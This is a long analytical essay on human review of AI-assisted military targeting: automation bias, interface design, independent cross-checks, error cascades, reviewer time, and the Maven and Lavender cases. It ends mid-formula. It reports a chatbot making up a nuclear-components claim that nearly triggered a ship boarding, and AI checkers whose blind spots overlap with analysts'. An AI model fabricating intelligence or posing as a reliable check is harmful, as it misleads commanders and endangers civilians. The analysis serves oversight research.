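People who are shown a conclusion tend to look for facts that support it. To counter this, an interface can show the strongest evidence against the recommendation and a rival hypothesis, such as that the vehicle is a crane and the warehouse now stores furniture. Intelligence services use a similar method on paper, called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists several explanations and marks the evidence that contradicts each.

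That method has had disappointing results. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Trained analysts skipped some steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may even have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. A single well-chosen objection on the screen would take much less effort than a full matrix, but the experiment did not test this approach. The software would also have to search the records that contain the objection. Before the Minab strike, a search of only the official target database would have missed the analyst's 2019 remark.

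Requiring written reasons is meant to make users feel accountable, so that they check more before making a decision they expect to justify. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An earlier experiment with professional pilots, *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), found no significant effect of accountability imposed by the experimenters. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

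The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected. An honest officer who writes a reason after approving a strike may invent details in the same way. The form should therefore require the reason before approval, with a link to a particular image or report. Neither experiment tested written reasons directly, so the case for using them to keep a record is stronger than the case for using them to counter automation bias.

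### How much to put on the screen

A crowded screen makes people more likely to pick out the recommendation and ignore the rest. Factors that can reduce automation bias include where the advice appears on the screen and whether users are given information instead of a recommendation, according to a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012). For example, "Long vehicle, four wheels visible, no markings" leaves more for an analyst to judge than "launcher: recommend strike".

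However, a short list can hide the decision that matters most. Like IAPS, War on the Rocks (2026) warns that an AI workflow can narrow the options before the commander knows there was a choice. A screen that shows only the top ten of sixty finds is easier to read, but it removes fifty options without the commander seeing them.

Developers can reduce this conflict by limiting the detail about each target while always showing that other options exist. Below the ten finds, the screen could show the line "50 more, ranked lower; 3 are within 100 metres of a clinic". Users should also be able to sort the list by something other than the system's ranking, such as the age of the evidence. These suggestions are not based on an experiment.

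### A screen for the vehicle at the warehouses

In the drone example, an analyst's screen could combine several of these measures. The second item would stay hidden until the analyst had answered the first.

> Object 4 of 60, infrared footage, 02:10 to 02:14
>
> 1. What is this vehicle? Launcher / truck / something else / cannot tell
> 2. You answered "cannot tell". The system's answer is "launcher or truck". In the March night test, such answers contained the right label 90 times out of 100. The test included no cranes.
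> 3. There is evidence against a military target. An image from last Thursday shows furniture lorries in this yard, and the only evidence for an ammunition store is two years old.
> 4. It is not known whether anyone is inside the warehouses. The drone watched for four minutes.
> 5. Proposing this target requires a link to an observation from outside this system that shows it is military. Pressing "challenge" disputes the label, and the challenge stays with the target until someone resolves it in writing.

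The order of the first two items has the best experimental support. Including information about testing also has some support, because cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5%) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). Items 3 and 5 are reasonable guesses. The score of 0.83, the ranking and the language model's summary remain available on request, but the analyst can look at the vehicle without them.

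"Cannot tell" must be an acceptable answer. If superiors treat it as a failure, analysts will guess, and the system's label will then confirm or replace a guess. Nobody has tested this combination of measures. An analyst who fills in the same form sixty times a night may start answering the first question with whatever brings up the next page fastest.

### What training can change

In its twelfth recommendation, the ICRC calls for every user to be trained in how the particular system works, how it generates outputs, and where it is weak, including how an enemy could deceive it. Training should also help users recognise and mitigate tendencies such as automation bias, and should continue through exercises and simulations in realistic settings. Kahn and colleagues report that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce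 the risk of automation bias. Nadibaidze and colleagues also recommend practical guidance and training in how to assess outputs critically.

Some direct evidence supports having users practise with a system that sometimes fails. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate complacency. The experiment was small and did not involve soldiers, but it suggests that letting users catch a system's errors is more useful than telling them it can make errors.

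A short introductory course could make users less careful. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with some knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with almost none. The survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show that teaching beginners the basics would increase their reliance. But a force should not assume that a one-hour briefing makes its officers more careful. It can test this by having them accept or reject a mix of right and wrong outputs before the course, immediately afterwards and six months later. If the course only makes users suspicious of everything, they will accept fewer wrong outputs but also reject more right ones.

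### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the required oversight. The policies then do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a human will catch its mistakes, and when the system fails, both the agency and the vendor can blame the human.

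Green wrote about civilian government, but his objection also applies to the assurances that a human always makes the final decision when Maven is used. Perry World House's commentary *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which users leave technical details to the system and spend more time on matters such as compliance with the law. This works only if the system gets those details right. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* observes that the legal debate about verifying targets has also focused on individual operators, especially their time, knowledge and biases.

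One reply is that armed forces can't drop human review, because the law places the decision on people. Reviewers can also help. The cadets resisted wrong AI advice in about nine out of ten trials, and people classifying birds with an AI did better than people or the AI alone. But these participants could see the evidence and were good at the task. A board that reads a man's score of 71 for "security threat" cannot see his intentions, and nobody has shown that its members predict threats well. The reply is therefore much more convincing when reviewers check a vehicle in a clear photograph than when they check a person's score.

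Green would keep human oversight but require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm. An armed force could meet the first two demands by measuring how often its own users accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. Public approval is harder to obtain for a classified system, though a parliamentary committee with access to the results could partly replace it. Some errors would remain outside any user's control. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation instructs personnel, through its official procedures, to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault.

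Reviewing targets one at a time also does not limit their total number. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. Even if every approval were correct, the destruction could far exceed what the force could have caused before. He and Yuval Shany suggest, among other responses, presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. This would limit destruction in a way no interface can, but it could also lead commanders to treat any harm below the threshold as acceptable, a worry Dorsey raises about casualty cut-offs. Shereshevsky adds that the rule must not encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians.

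## Cross-checking against independent sources

An analyst who challenges the label "launcher" still needs information from outside the system to find out what the vehicle is. Under the ICRC's thirteenth preliminary recommendation, users must assess information from all reasonably available sources and must not rely on an output as the sole basis for a legal assessment. The ICRC reasons that other sources may show where an output is incomplete, inaccurate or fails to reflect local circumstances. The recommendation covers decisions about whom to intern or detain as well as targeting.

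Fusion software makes the rule harder to follow. Maven already combines so many sources that any "other" information an officer finds may already be part of its output. Going back to the drone's footage is still worthwhile because it can show that the software misread it, but to discover that a database entry behind the map is false, the officer needs information the system never had. For urban warfare, the ICRC recommends using online open-source repositories to learn where civilians and civilian objects are.

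### What makes a check independent

Two checks are independent if a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. In practice, independence depends on where the information comes from, how the checker examines it, and what the checker already knows.

A trade register that lists a furniture shop at the address provides an independent check on the database entry "ammunition store", because somebody else compiled it for another purpose. A second database that copied the entry adds no evidence. In the detained mechanic's file, the informant's report supports the phone records only if the informant knows about the man from something other than the calls.

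The method used for a cross-check matters because two analysts who study the same dark footage are limited by the same lack of detail. Radar measures shape and metal, so it may distinguish a launcher from a lorry when an infrared camera can't. Phoning the warehouse's owner is another method, though the owner may lie.

The checker should also not know the first answer, just as an analyst should judge a picture before seeing the system's label. It is better to send only the footage and the question "What is this vehicle?", without mentioning that the vehicle is already on a strike list. If reviewers receive only footage of suspicious vehicles, they can infer the answer from the request itself, so a force should mix in footage of ordinary lorries.

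### What correlation does to a second check

Suppose each of two checks misses a wrong label with probability p. Their correlation r measures how far the misses coincide. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both checks always miss the same errors. The chance that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

This follows from the definition of correlation. The chance that both miss, minus the p² expected from unrelated checks, is the covariance of the misses. Dividing the covariance by the variance p(1 − p) gives r, and rearranging gives the formula. With p at 10%, the results are:

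| Correlation r | Both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Two analysts who read the same database are a typical example of checks that are not fully independent. Suppose that 5 of every 100 wrong entries leave no trace of the mistake anywhere in the database, so both analysts miss them. Each analyst also overlooks 5 of the remaining 95 through separate lapses of attention. Each then misses 10% of the errors, and about 5.3% are missed by both, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between their misses. A third analyst would lower the share missed by everyone only to just above 5%, and adding more analysts could not lower it below 5%.

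A check that draws on separate information can catch more errors than a second analyst reading the same file, even if the check is less accurate on its own. If the first analyst misses 10% of errors and the separate check misses 30%, the two together miss 10% × 30%, or 3%. An incomplete civilian map can therefore be more useful than another expert with the same file.

Systems fed by one sensor share its weaknesses. If a detector, a tracker and a change-detection program all receive a drone's infrared picture, a lorry with a heater under its tarpaulin may fool all three, and the commander then sees three systems in agreement. Adding radar would help until the enemy added sheet metal to fool the radar too. The correlation between two sensors' errors is not a fixed property of the equipment, because the enemy can work to raise it.

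Two models trained on the same data also tend to make the same errors. If the training images contain no cranes, both models may call a crane a launcher, even if their designs differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

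Developing systems separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently either. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of 27 programs written separately to one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program ran on a million test cases, and the programs failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict. Different people can make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

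A force can estimate r, the correlation between two teams' misses, in an exercise. It plants 200 wrong entries and has the two teams look for them separately. If each team misses 20 and their misses are independent, about 2 entries will get past both. If 11 get past both, the joint miss rate is 5.5% and r is 0.5. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, since almost any pair of checks will do well on obvious mistakes.

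### Errors that pass from one system to the next

Systems can also fail in sequence, when one program uses another's output without checking it. The ICRC warns that when several decision-support systems contribute to one process, an error in one can compound or cascade across all the planning. It cites Arthur Holland Michel's 2024 report on computation in military decision-making, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*.

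The warehouse entry shows how this could happen. Suppose the building is actually a furniture workshop where six people sleep. Because the database lists it as an ammunition store, a casualty program counts no residents and predicts no deaths. A ranking program moves the building up the target list. A third program recommends a heavier bomb, since ammunition stores often have thick walls. The commander's summary describes a valuable target, a suitable weapon and no expected harm to civilians. All three findings come from one false entry, though they look like separate reasons to attack. Because of the same entry, the casualty estimate omits the people whom the heavier bomb would kill.

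Staff have fewer opportunities to catch such an error when the whole process runs in one program. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes demonstrations in which Maven works this way. When staff had to move a detection by hand between eight or nine systems, the work was slow, but each transfer gave another person a chance to ask where the label came from.

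Novak (2026), in *'Almost Started a War'*, relays a CNN report that the US military planned to board a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East because of a claim that it carried components for nuclear weapons. An analyst at a special operations command had got the claim from a chatbot, which had made it up. The military backed out at the last minute. One source told CNN that the incident was part of a trend. The sources are anonymous and Novak notes that details are scarce, but if the account is right, Recommendation 13 would have required someone to look for a second source before planning began.

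Developers can make cascades easier to see by linking every output to the observations behind it. The commander's screen could then show, for example, that four findings rest on one source. If an analyst later disputes the ammunition entry, the software could use the links to mark the ranking, the casualty estimate and the summary as disputed too, including copies that staff have already sent on.

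### The checks that armed forces already have

Armed forces checked targets long before they had AI, and most of the procedures remain in place. One of them is positive identification, which means establishing with reasonable certainty, before an attack, that the object is a lawful target. Under US joint doctrine, in a section updated in April 2026, a combatant command should consider criteria for it, according to the Los Angeles Times. The procedure works best when someone can watch the target. An observer who sees a ladder on the supposed launcher can recognize it as a fire engine and stop the attack. For a fixed building, identification can involve only confirming that the outline and coordinates match the file, as they did at Minab.

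A no-strike list can stop a planner from targeting a clinic by mistake only if the clinic is on the list, and a planner may take its absence as evidence that the building is not protected. Because the American target lists and no-strike lists come from the same database, a building wrongly recorded as military is almost certain to be missing from the no-strike list too. A force could reduce this risk by compiling the no-strike list from registers that it does not maintain itself, such as those of education ministries and aid agencies. An enemy might register a missile depot as a school, so planners should treat a listing as a reason to investigate the building, not as proof that it is civilian.

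Target vetting is the procedure that most directly checks whether the intelligence is right. Former officials told Bloomberg that reviewers look at any disagreement about what a target is and at any new imagery. Under the joint doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed, vetting is an "optional process" that the commander may start once the target list exists. One former senior intelligence official called skipping it before the opening day of a campaign "unthinkable". CENTCOM vetted targets before the attack on Iran, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone initiated this optional process.

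Even a mandatory review might have missed the school, because the analyst's 2019 remark was in a tool with no link to the target database. How well vetting works depends on which disagreements and images reach the reviewers. Still, optional vetting is hard to defend for a fixed building in a populated area, where there is usually time to vet the target and a strike based on an old label can kill many people.

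Lawyers can stop a strike that would be unlawful on the stated facts, for instance because the bomb is too large for a street of houses, but they seldom collect those facts themselves. Albergotti's sources say that military lawyers scrutinise CENTCOM's target list and that a target identified as a school would have been removed. Their review did not help in this case because the file described the school as a naval base.

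AI may make the legal check less independent. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the Claude model in Maven drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from that draft receives the commander's facts along with an argument for accepting them. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the law sets no explicit limit on where in the targeting process AI may be used. A force would therefore have to set its own, for example by requiring the lawyer to write a first opinion from the underlying images and reports before opening the draft.

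The last look, in the final day or two before a planned strike, can catch recent changes, such as families sheltering in an empty barracks. In the practice Albergotti describes, reviewers who notice an anomaly ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. But reviewers often need that comparison to notice the anomaly. Without it, he writes, reviewers at Minab had little reason to doubt the label. A force could avoid this problem by running the comparison on every fixed target and giving reviewers the result.

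Five procedures offer much less protection when they all miss the same wrong labels. If each missed 20% of wrong labels and their misses were unrelated, only about 1 wrong label in 3,000 would pass all five. But if 1 wrong label in 20 cannot be detected from any of the records the procedures use, at least 1 in 20 will pass, however careful the people are.

### Who settles a disagreement

Someone has to resolve the disagreements that cross-checks reveal. Because the commander decides which targets to strike, the question of what a building is may be left to the officer whose operation depends on destroying it.

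Settling the disagreement by vote would be worse, because three programs that read the same infrared picture would outvote the one analyst who has seen furniture lorries in the yard. A better default is the rule in Additional Protocol I that presumes civilian status in case of doubt. If one competent reviewer says "school" and another says "barracks", and neither can show the other to be wrong, the building's status is in doubt and it should stay off the target list until someone obtains new information.

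A force could separate the factual question from the decision to attack. An intelligence officer outside the operation would resolve the dispute in writing, citing an observation that neither reviewer had. The commander could drop the target at any time but could approve it only after the officer had resolved the dispute. The commander would still make the legal decision, judging whether the evidence is sufficient and the expected harm acceptable.

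Independent checks can delay lawful attacks. Suppose five unrelated checks each wrongly object to 5% of valid targets. Together they hold up 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of those targets. Correlated checks would hold up fewer because their false objections overlap, so the independence that catches more errors also creates more work for reviewers. If a force has too few reviewers to handle that work, commanders will be tempted to dismiss objections, and an enemy who learns that one planted rumour stops an attack will plant more.

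### The case for AI as a checker

Software could do some of this checking. It can compare every target with old and new images, public listings and registers, at a scale that analysts can't match. Asianet Newsable reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, credits AI tools with making safety checks and target verification more consistent. He says that one person can now do in four hours what took 50 people two weeks. At 40 hours a week each, that reduces 4,000 hours of work to 4. Some of the time saved could be used for much more checking, but the change could also remove 49 people, any of whom might have noticed signs of a civilian site, such as a playground.

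The ICRC also says that AI tools can probably help collect and synthesise open sources, and it suggests systems that track civilian populations, alert forces to their presence or recognise emblems such as the red cross. These uses give the software information that the original targeting file may lack.

Some targeting experts hope for an automated comparison with public maps, which would be fairly simple. The software would take a target's coordinates, find every map entry within 100 metres, and send the file to a person if any entry is a school, clinic or place of worship. A force would need its own dated copy of the map, because live searches could reveal the target list to the company that runs the map.

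Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian buildings, and that the comparison flags 8 of them along with 5% of the other 990. Only 14% of its roughly 58 flags are right. That rate is good for a checker, although it would be terrible for a system that proposes targets. People reopen 58 files and find 8 civilian buildings that the force would otherwise have attacked. The danger is that the other 942 files now appear to have passed a check, although they still include two civilian buildings.

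The people who draw public maps do not copy military databases, so most of the maps' errors should be unrelated to the military's. This is the strongest reason to use them. However, public maps may omit a school that opened in a basement last month, and strangers can edit some of them.

### The Pentagon's agents and Palantir's

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". It promises precision and less collateral risk. It does not mention public maps, no-strike lists or a search for contrary evidence, although the Los Angeles Times presented Agent Network as something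 like an automated map check. The announcement names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners, but not Central Command, which ran the strikes on Iran.

The agents may also be closely tied to the systems whose errors they would need to catch. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the project aims to embed them in command systems such as Maven. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) lists Palantir, which makes Maven, and a firm called Lumbra among the key contractors. If an agent reads a false label in Maven and looks there for supporting evidence, it will probably find some.

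In October 2026, Sankar told CBS News that after the Minab strike Palantir had built AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own". If this means the government's target data, Palantir has begun to look for the kind of fault that it earlier said was not its job to identify. Sankar also rejected Bloomberg's report of over-reliance on Maven and called human error the likely cause. However, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) notes that Bloomberg's report cites officials involved in the Pentagon's own review. Palantir has a commercial interest in its version, and by November *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) was describing the company's focus on civilian protection as a sales pitch.

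Some doubts about these tools apply to agents in general. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each piece of text it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. This limit matters for an agent that has to weigh a whole intelligence file, but much less for measuring the distance from a target to the nearest school, which ordinary software can do. Developers should use a language model only for tasks that need one, such as reading a school's website in Persian.

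Supervision is another problem. A defence intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. People cannot judge how much to rely on a checking agent's approval unless they know how often it misses errors.

### When a second check makes things worse

An AI checker can increase the number of errors that get through if people rely on it and it shares their blind spots. For two checks with different miss rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss is

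p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose analysts working alone miss 10% of wrong labels. The force then adds an agent that misses 20%. The analysts, expecting the agent to catch mistakes, look less carefully and now miss 30%. If the misses are unrelated, the two together miss 6%, which is an improvement. If the correlation r between their misses is 0.5, because the agent reads the same records as the analysts, they miss about 15%, which is worse than the 10% the analysts missed alone.

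Nobody has measured these rates for real targeting staff, but the concern is plausible. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that there is a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review".

The agent's answer may reduce this risk if it is worded so that the analyst can see what remains to be done, as in "no school found within 100 metres in the public map of 3 June; no image newer than 2019 examined". A green tick marked "verified" can encourage the analyst to stop looking. A force could also allow agents to raise objections but never to clear a target or close an objection that a person has raised. An agent would then have no power to speed up an approval, though people might still feel reassured when it raised no objection.

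As of November 2026, no independent test of Agent Network or Palantir's checking agents appears to be public. The Pentagon promises "rigorous testing" of its project, but its announcement includes no results. The nearest outside evidence is a simulation by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69–72% of the simulation's trials. This result is for a general model in one simulated scenario, so it is weak evidence of how often specialised agents would fail on real files. It does undercut the assumption that a capable model will recognise a school without a system designed for that purpose.

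Evidence on results in the field concerns older tools. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, also reports no evidence that it made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths after AI was introduced does not show that AI caused it, since the number and kind of strikes may also have changed. But given the lack of evidence for a benefit, those who say that more AI will protect civilians bear the burden of proof.

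A useful test would give the same files to analysts alone, to agents alone and to analysts working with agents. An evaluator independent of the vendor and the command would know which labels were wrong, and would count the errors each arrangement missed and the valid targets it delayed. The agents' detection rate alone would not be enough, because it does not show whether agents miss the same errors as analysts or whether analysts become less careful when working with agents. The files should include the Minab record as it stood just before the strike, since reviewers had overlooked its error for years.

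## The time and staff that review needs

Every cross-check takes somebody's time. Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations a day and 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift. Together they have 14,400 minutes, which leaves 14.4 minutes per case. If two people must review each case, each of them gets 7.2 minutes. In general,

minutes per review = 60 × R × H / (N × k)

where R is the number of reviewers, H the hours each works, N the number of cases and k the number of reviews per case.

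Real reviewers would have less time than this. If meals, handovers and briefings take a third of the shift, the 14.4 minutes per case falls to 9.6. Cases also bunch together. If half the day's recommendations arrive within four hours at night, when ten reviewers are on duty, they have 4.8 minutes for each case. A reviewer could look at the newest image of the warehouses in that time, but probably couldn't ask for another drone flight or find out why furniture lorries are in the yard.

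Two separate half-hour reviews of every case would take 1,000 hours a day, so the force would need 84 reviewers. Halving the number of recommendations would add as much review time per case as doubling the staff.

More review time helps little if nothing in the file contradicts a false entry. A force could measure the effect of time by giving different groups of reviewers 1, 5, 15 or 30 minutes per case in the exercise with planted errors.

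### Lavender

The best-known account of very short reviews concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza. UPI (2024) cites a Guardian report that Israel used it to identify 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. According to an excerpt from Abraham's investigation in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists in the first weeks of the war, without requiring them to check why the system had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. According to The Conversation, another program, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families.

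The figure of about 20 seconds per person comes from an officer identified as B., who said he handled dozens of people a day. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the officers did checks "at first", which suggests that the reviews became shorter over time. Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, less than one day's work for the 20 reviewers in the example. At 14.4 minutes each, it would take them 37 days. But 37,000 is the reported number of people marked, not attacked, and B. may not have been typical.

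Officers also had a reason to hurry. According to Ynetnews, one told reporters that superiors were "always pressuring us" to provide more targets. Ynetnews also reports that the error rate came from an intelligence unit, which checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that 90% were right. The unit presumably sampled people whom Lavender had marked. If so, and if the checkers judged membership correctly, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong to an armed group. The rate would apply only to the threshold in use when the unit took its sample.

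The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions the military imposes. It also said its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target. It rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

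The two accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicts membership of an armed group. Their descriptions of the review process could both be accurate, because the military described what its rules require and Abraham's sources described what officers did. Opinio Juris also finds the accounts partly compatible. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a file may have recorded that as an independent examination. The military's statement doesn't give a minimum review time, the number of analysts or the share of targets they rejected, so it doesn't show how thorough the examinations were.

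RUSI points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The public does not know how many officers worked at B.'s pace, how long that practice lasted, or how many people the army attacked mainly because of a score. Kahn and colleagues doubt that officers made decisions within seconds. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, a reviewer would have needed other sources, and time to consult them, to find the faults.

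### Speed and staffing in the war on Iran

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared target lists before the war, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. But when an officer noticed something odd about a target that day, it was one of about 42 being struck that hour. Over the first 38 days, US forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day.

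An older figure for Maven is a closer measure of the time a person spends on each target. The Conversation's *Gaza war* cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that an operator could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the time per target fell from two minutes to 45 seconds. Other people may have worked on a target for hours before the operator saw it. At 80 an hour, one operator could approve 960 targets in a 12-hour shift, nearly the whole daily load in the example.

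Palantir claims that one person can now do in four hours what took 50 people two weeks. This comparison measures only work completed and includes no error rate, so it can't show whether the one person catches as many mistakes as the 50 did.

The Pentagon also cut its civilian protection staff. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme had placed people in the regional commands to help officers understand local conditions and limit civilian harm. Turse (2026) reported the cuts in The Intercept article *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. According to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which gives his figures, Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one during 2025, and the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 to nine.

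Rose and Allam (2026) investigated the same cuts for ProPublica in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Pete Hegseth Cut the CHMR Program in 2025?* relays their findings that Central Command had 16 such staff, said it needed at least nine, and was left with one. The two starting figures differ, but both counts end at one. Hegseth had polled senior commanders first, and officials said all of them opposed ending the programme. A memo from the time warned that scaling it back would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

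One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 12 hours would have 43 seconds for each. The team's job was never to review every target, and the wrong database entry at Minab had gone uncorrected through several reviews, so eight more people might not have saved the school. But a single person can't track where civilians are across a country the size of Iran. A defence official replied that Maven provides a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. Truthout reports that personnel now use Maven and another AI tool, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment, so a false record in Maven could affect that assessment as well as the proposed targets. Rose and Allam report that the Pentagon may partly restore the programme, after US forces killed hundreds of noncombatants.

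### Approval and verification

Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, Lyngaas reports. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

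An operator can approve a target with one click, so approvals can come about as fast as software proposes targets. Verifying that a proposal is correct may require a new image, a phone call or a colleague who knows the town. An operator who approves 80 targets an hour has made 80 decisions, but has had no time to verify anything that isn't already on the screen. Hegseth's assurance and the witnesses' concern can therefore both be justified.

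War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western militaries cannot keep their current standard of oversight while targeting at machine speed. It recommends that allied governments decide now which judgements should remain human, and use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up attacks. The review arithmetic supports the first claim only if a force acts on everything the software proposes. A force that accepts fewer targets can keep its standard, but loses some of the speed for which it bought the software.

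### Building in tactical patience

Tactical patience means delaying an attack that a force could already carry out, in order to learn more first. For example, a drone crew might watch a warehouse until morning to see who arrives for work. According to an article in Wavell Room, a faster tempo often increases the risk to civilians, and armed forces use tactical patience to reduce that risk. The ICRC's fifteenth preliminary recommendation asks armed forces to consider how to preserve tactical patience when they use AI, possibly by deliberately slowing down at certain points in planning, but it does not specify for how long. The ICRC also warns that speed can lead to miscalculation and escalation, which endanger soldiers as well as civilians.

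Once software removes the delays of older procedures, a force has to schedule time for deliberation. It can do this by capping the number of cases per day according to the number of reviewers. If every case needs two half-hour reviews, 20 reviewers working 12 hours each can handle 240 cases a day. Out of 1,000 cases, the other 760 must wait or drop out. When five reviewers are ill, the cap falls to 180.

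A cap gives more influence to whoever chooses the 240 cases. If the software's ranking determines the choice, reviewers may never see a well-documented military target that it ranked 300th, while a furniture workshop with a false label takes one of the 240 places. The cap must also count buildings, because a planner could otherwise submit a compound of 12 buildings as one target. At Minab, such an entry could have included the school.

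Software could prevent 20-second approvals by locking the approval button for ten minutes, but a reviewer could still open six files at once and wait without reading them. The rule would work better if the reviewer also had to complete a task, such as comparing two dated images. Supervisors could also look for reviewers who always finish exactly when the button unlocks.

Some targets need more time than others. A building will usually still be there tomorrow, and its label may be years old, so a longer review costs little and may find a lot. Decisions about people also need more time, since no image shows whether someone belongs to an armed group. The 20 reviewers could divide their 14,400 minutes like this:

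| Type of target | Cases a day | Review time per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed buildings | 120 | 60 minutes | 7,200 minutes |
| People | 40 | 120 minutes | 4,800 minutes |
| Vehicles and other mobile targets | 120 | 20 minutes | 2,400 minutes |

A force could also require staff to spend some of the time AI saves on verification. If Palantir's figures are right, the software saves about 4,000 hours on the job that once took 50 people. A tenth of that time would be enough to review each of about 400 targets twice, for half an hour each time. The force would need its own record of how long the work took before it adopted the software, since the vendor benefits from a high estimate. Commanders who bought the system to free up staff will probably resist the rule.

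### When delay costs lives

The military objection to review is that it gives an enemy time to act. Lyngaas explains this using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop", in which fighters observe, orient, decide and act, and whoever completes the loop fastest has the advantage. While a crew waits 20 minutes to strike, a launcher may fire on a town or disappear into a tunnel.

Planners can compare the two risks when they set standard review times. A review is likely to save more lives than it costs if

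e × c > s × h

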